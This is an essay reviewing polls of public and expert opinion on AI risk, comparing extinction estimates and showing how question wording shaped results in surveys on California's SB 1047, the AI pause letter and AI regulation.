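The public attributed a similar share of extinction risk to AI in both formats. When asked for percentages, people put extinction from any cause at 5% and extinction from AI at 2%, which is 40% of the total. In the "1 in X" format, the medians were 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, or 50%. People seem to have a fairly steady sense of how AI compares with other threats, but almost no fixed idea of how large the threat is.

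Nobody seems to have put the "1 in X" question to AI experts. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. She doubts that the effect would justify dismissing the 5% figure, because a researcher who really meant 0.0001% would probably round it to 0% or 1%. She adds that respondents who have thought more about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, whereas we might expect lower ones if reflection made people realise how small the risk was.

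I find this fairly persuasive against a 600,000-fold error, but wording affects experts' answers too. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

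Rethink Priorities got a much higher figure from the public, a median estimate of about a 15% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. But the most common answer was about 1%, so "the public thinks there is a 15% chance" would describe few of the people who answered. Together with the tournament results, this makes it hard to say that the public has any particular estimate of the risk.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

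The public gave lower estimates than experts when asked about a smaller disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked all three groups how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

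This reverses the order in Pew's survey, where the public was more likely than the experts to expect "major harm to humans". The two studies used different experts and took place almost two years apart, but I suspect the definition of harm explains much of the difference. Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a technology used worldwide over 25 years. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and experts may find it easier than other people to imagine how these would happen. Yam told 80,000 Hours that when Pew asked people to describe the risks of AI in their own words, a notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Someone who pictures AI harm as a machine uprising may well think it unlikely.

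The panel also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute does not give the public's answer in its summary, so the two groups can't be compared on the question where a comparison would matter most.

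These two figures also do not give the experts' overall estimate, which depends partly on how likely they think rapid progress is. The institute asked panel members to predict what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted 23%, which the institute reported in November 2025 as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. A predicted share of votes is not a probability, since someone can expect a candidate to get 45% of the vote and give her almost no chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording that December, after readers pointed out the mistake. The 23% therefore cannot be used to combine the slow and rapid forecasts into a single risk.

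## Whether wording and weak opinions produce the results

Some of the most widely quoted American polls on AI policy come from organisations that want a particular policy. One such organisation is the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that Daniel Colson founded in 2023 to campaign for cautious regulation. Its *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* says the field lacks an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and describes a plan to use polling to win lawmakers' attention and press them to act.

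YouGov ran the institute's first survey, of 1,001 voters, in July 2023. In it, 72% preferred to slow down AI development, 8% preferred to speed it up, and 76% believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The institute's release gives two figures for the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 83% near the top and 86% further down.

Critics object more to the AI Policy Institute's longer questions, which can run to several paragraphs, than to short ones like these. Someone who has never thought about an AI policy learns about it from the preamble, so its writer chooses which dangers and objections come to mind. The answer options matter too. The institute's *New Polling* reports that 81% of voters in toss-up House districts supported "regulatory guardrails" and 8% wanted no regulation. But "guardrails" could mean almost any rule, so a voter who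 wants very light regulation could easily be among the 81%.

Pro-technology groups make similar complaints about polls on AI and jobs. In March 2026 ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, criticized a report by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats. *Polling as Propaganda* accuses the firm of presenting a party messaging document as a study of public opinion. That criticism is fair for the last part of the report, which compares videos by how much they increase support for Democrats. The sample script claims that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, which ITIF says has no credible empirical basis. If ITIF is right, the script fails AAPOR's standard for message testing.

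ITIF is less fair to the opinion questions. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) asked people to choose between two statements, and 64% said America is rigged for the elite while 26% said it is mostly fair. ITIF says Blue Rose treated a rigged economy as an established fact and then counted the 64% as confirmation, but the question let people reject that view. ITIF also criticises a question that set help for workers who lose their jobs against incentives for tech companies. ITIF's quotation leaves out the best argument for the incentives, that they would help America outcompete the rest of the world. Even in full, though, the question forces a choice between two things a government could do at once.

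ITIF also prefers the result that suits it. It says "actual public sentiment" is almost evenly split, with 44% optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic. But Blue Rose also asked about AI's long-term impact on society, and on that question only 18% were optimistic and 39% were pessimistic.

### The polls on California's SB 1047

Supporters of regulation accused industry of the same thing in 2024, over a poll on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to make safety plans. If a model caused or imminently threatened serious harm, the state's attorney general could have sued a developer that had ignored its plan or fallen short of industry practice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

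Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reports a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. He told respondents that the bill would make "small startup companies" pay potentially tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't implement "orders from state bureaucrats". He added that some people expected such rules to drive investment and jobs out of California, and gave no argument for the bill. The previous question mentioned estimates that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state.

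The American Prospect obtained the full wording and pointed out that the bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million to train a model, and few people would call those developers small startups. The Chamber replied that its question came directly from the bill's language. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called it a "manipulative push poll question". The question was plainly leading, though it wasn't a push poll in AAPOR's strict sense.

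The AI Policy Institute made the bill sound much more attractive. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) told people that developers would have to run safety tests and would be liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken "appropriate precautions". It then presented supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' complaints about red tape, harm to small developers and "fear mongering". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that the institute's wording was much fairer than the Chamber's. The wording may still have favored the bill, since few people oppose appropriate precautions and an opponent might not have chosen to accuse the other side of fear mongering.

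The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of early August found similar support. In September the institute answered its critics by writing a new poll with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. Its *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the new wording, which put the opponents' case first. The opponents' argument in the poll was now that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify).

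Net support in this table is the share in favour minus the share against.

| Poll | Dates and sample, 2024 | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SB 1047 Survey* | 9 July, 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% | +39 |
| AI Policy Institute | 4–5 August, 1,000 voters | 65% | 25% | +40 |
| Rosenblatt, for the Chamber | 9–12 August, 1,005 likely voters | 28% | 46% | −18 |
| AI Policy Institute, with Ball | 13–14 September, 1,018 likely voters | 62% | 25% | +37 |

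Most of the 58-point gap in net support between the two August polls surely comes from the wording. The polls were less than a week apart, and Wiener did not make his main amendments until after both. Nobody assigned Californians at random to one description or the other, so other differences between the polls could also have affected the results. For example, the Chamber surveyed likely voters, while the institute's August poll covered voters in general. But the institute's September poll also covered likely voters, and its result was close to the institute's earlier ones.

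Support was even higher when the question included no opposing argument. David Binder Research polled Californians for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, and found 77% in favour with a question that mentioned disasters such as a power grid failure. The institute reported 70% support in late August, but The American Prospect gives no figure for opposition, so we can't calculate net support.

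The September result is the hardest to dismiss, because a critic of the bill helped write the questions. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that gave the supporters' account of the fight, calls it an adversarial collaboration, meaning a study designed jointly by people on opposing sides. The institute's release does not quote Ball on whether he accepted the result. The majority also shrank in later questions. After more arguments from both sides, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people on each side, the figures were 48% and 33%. Respondents were asked whom they agreed with, not whether they supported the bill, but their answers suggest that a hard-fought public campaign could have narrowed the bill's lead.

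Many people in the July survey had no settled opinion. Although 59% supported the bill, only 47% thought their representatives should vote for it, while 15% were against and 38% were unsure. Yet when the institute asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without offering "not sure" as an answer, almost everyone chose one of the three, including nearly all of the 38% who had been unsure about the vote. Rethink Priorities (2023) warns that polls on AI may collect such "pseudo-opinions", which people form on the spot because someone has asked.

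### Experiments with wording

A pollster can measure the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. YouGov did this in April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause in some AI development. YouGov had first told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and found 69% in favour of a pause and 13% against. Critics objected that the question gave only one side. YouGov then split a new sample of 1,000 adult citizens between three versions:

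| Version | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% | +35 |
| Original wording | 61% | 19% | +42 |
| Original wording plus the critics' reply | 60% | 20% | +40 |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. If about a third of the sample saw each version, chance alone could make support differ by about 7 points between two groups, so the test rules out a large effect but not a small one. Support for the original wording fell 8 points between the two polls, which is more than the difference between any two versions. The timing, the sample or the order of the questions must also have mattered.

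YouGov also tested whether its earlier questions had frightened people into saying they were worried about extinction. In the second poll it moved the pause question to the end, listed eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned.

Rethink Priorities repeated the pause question that month with 2,444 adults. It told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and it included the opposing view of others. A smaller majority, 51%, still supported the pause, while 25% opposed it.

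Wording mattered little for the pause but a lot for SB 1047. YouGov's three versions changed the arguments but always described the same policy, a six-month pause, whereas the Chamber and the AI Policy Institute disagreed about what the bill would do. The explanation may be that people are fairly resistant to one-sided arguments about a policy they can picture, but can't recognise a misleading description of a law they haven't read.

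How pollsters describe AI may also affect the answers. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI, while Monmouth University had found only 9% three months earlier. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities suspects made people think of frightening machines. However, the polls also differed on whether a federal agency should regulate AI, with 70% in favour in one and 55% in the other, even though they worded that question very similarly. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from the samples or the timing.

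The alternative a pollster offers can also change the answer. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 57% of likely voters would ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules. Support for the same ban, worded identically, fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards.

Favourable information can also reduce support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an online experiment with 2,142 Americans, which they preregistered by publishing their plan before collecting the data. Messages about AI's benefits for the environment made people more optimistic about its environmental impact and less supportive of regulation. Industry could use such messages as easily as campaigners could use frightening preambles.

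A single event can apparently change people's estimates of extinction risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's median estimate rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a conversation, and the people least familiar with the topic changed their answers the most. The study had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend, so we can't say how much the same event would change the general public's estimates.

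### What agreement between polls can prove

Defenders of these polls point out that the direction of the results hardly changes with the wording. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute wrote all eight questions, so results from other pollsters are better evidence. The probability-sample polls that Roser gathered all leaned negative, and Pew's respondents worried more about too little regulation than too much.

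The preference for regulation also holds when voters hear one of the most common arguments against it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports a poll of 1,741 registered voters, who still preferred regulation when told it could mean falling behind China.

This agreement is good evidence that Americans are worried about AI and broadly want the government to regulate it, but poor evidence of how many would support a particular law. The institute's polls on SB 1047 all found net support between +37 and +40, but they also all described the bill as a set of safety requirements. Repeating a description can show that people respond to it consistently, but not that they would respond the same way to an opponent's description.

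A public that generally supports regulation can also have some sympathy for arguments against it. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that about 80% of voters wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children. In the same survey, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed with a statement by the White House adviser David Sacks that called for "getting a lot of red tape out of the way". A voter can consistently hold both views, but a campaigner on either side could quote only the result that supports their case.

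### How much people care

An opinion may be sincere and still have little influence on how someone votes. Pollsters use "salience" to mean how much an issue matters to people when nobody has prompted them about it. The AI Policy Institute conceded at its launch that AI was less salient than other political issues.

In the June 2026 poll that Jain discusses, 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who prioritised AI therefore did not call extinction likely, and were presumably more concerned about something else, such as jobs.

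People rate AI as much more important when a pollster asks about it directly. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Few people would say that such a plan is unimportant, whereas naming AI as one of their top two issues means leaving out something like the cost of living. When Rethink Priorities asked in 2023 how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, 72% said only a little or not at all. Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in early 2026, but found that it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

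One explanation for the gap between 27% and 6% is that the belief in extinction is weakly held. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. The unstable answers in the "1 in X" experiment support his argument.

Another explanation is that people believe in the danger but see nothing they can do about it. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may worry more about job loss than extinction because they feel they have more control over it. Pew's respondents had little confidence in government regulation of AI, so voters may also doubt that politicians can help. Low salience alone doesn't prove that people aren't really worried. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 70% thought it at least somewhat likely that nuclear weapons would wipe out humanity, yet nuclear war is rarely a leading election issue.

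People may also expect extinction to be a long way off. Rethink Priorities found that 22% thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, but only 9% thought so within 10 years. Voters who expect a catastrophe decades from now may still reasonably vote on immediate concerns such as rent.

Shallow belief seems the strongest explanation for the answers about extinction, because it also explains why the estimates are unstable, but the other explanations probably apply to some voters. When people say extinction is likely, a pollster could learn more by asking when they expect it and whether they think any government could prevent it.

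Familiar harms may be more likely than catastrophic ones to make AI a voting issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) uses survey data from five countries to argue that campaigners should talk about everyday concerns such as jobs, relationships and mental health, because these can lead the public to demand rules that also reduce larger risks.

Toscano and Stone tested some of these issues before the 2026 midterm elections. They randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI, then asked people whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harms to children. Republicans nationally were close to neutral on limiting state regulation and on speeding up permits for data-centre power. Toscano and Stone warn against taking people's predictions about their own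 votes too literally. Their experiment also gave people the candidate's position on AI, which many voters would not otherwise have known or thought about.
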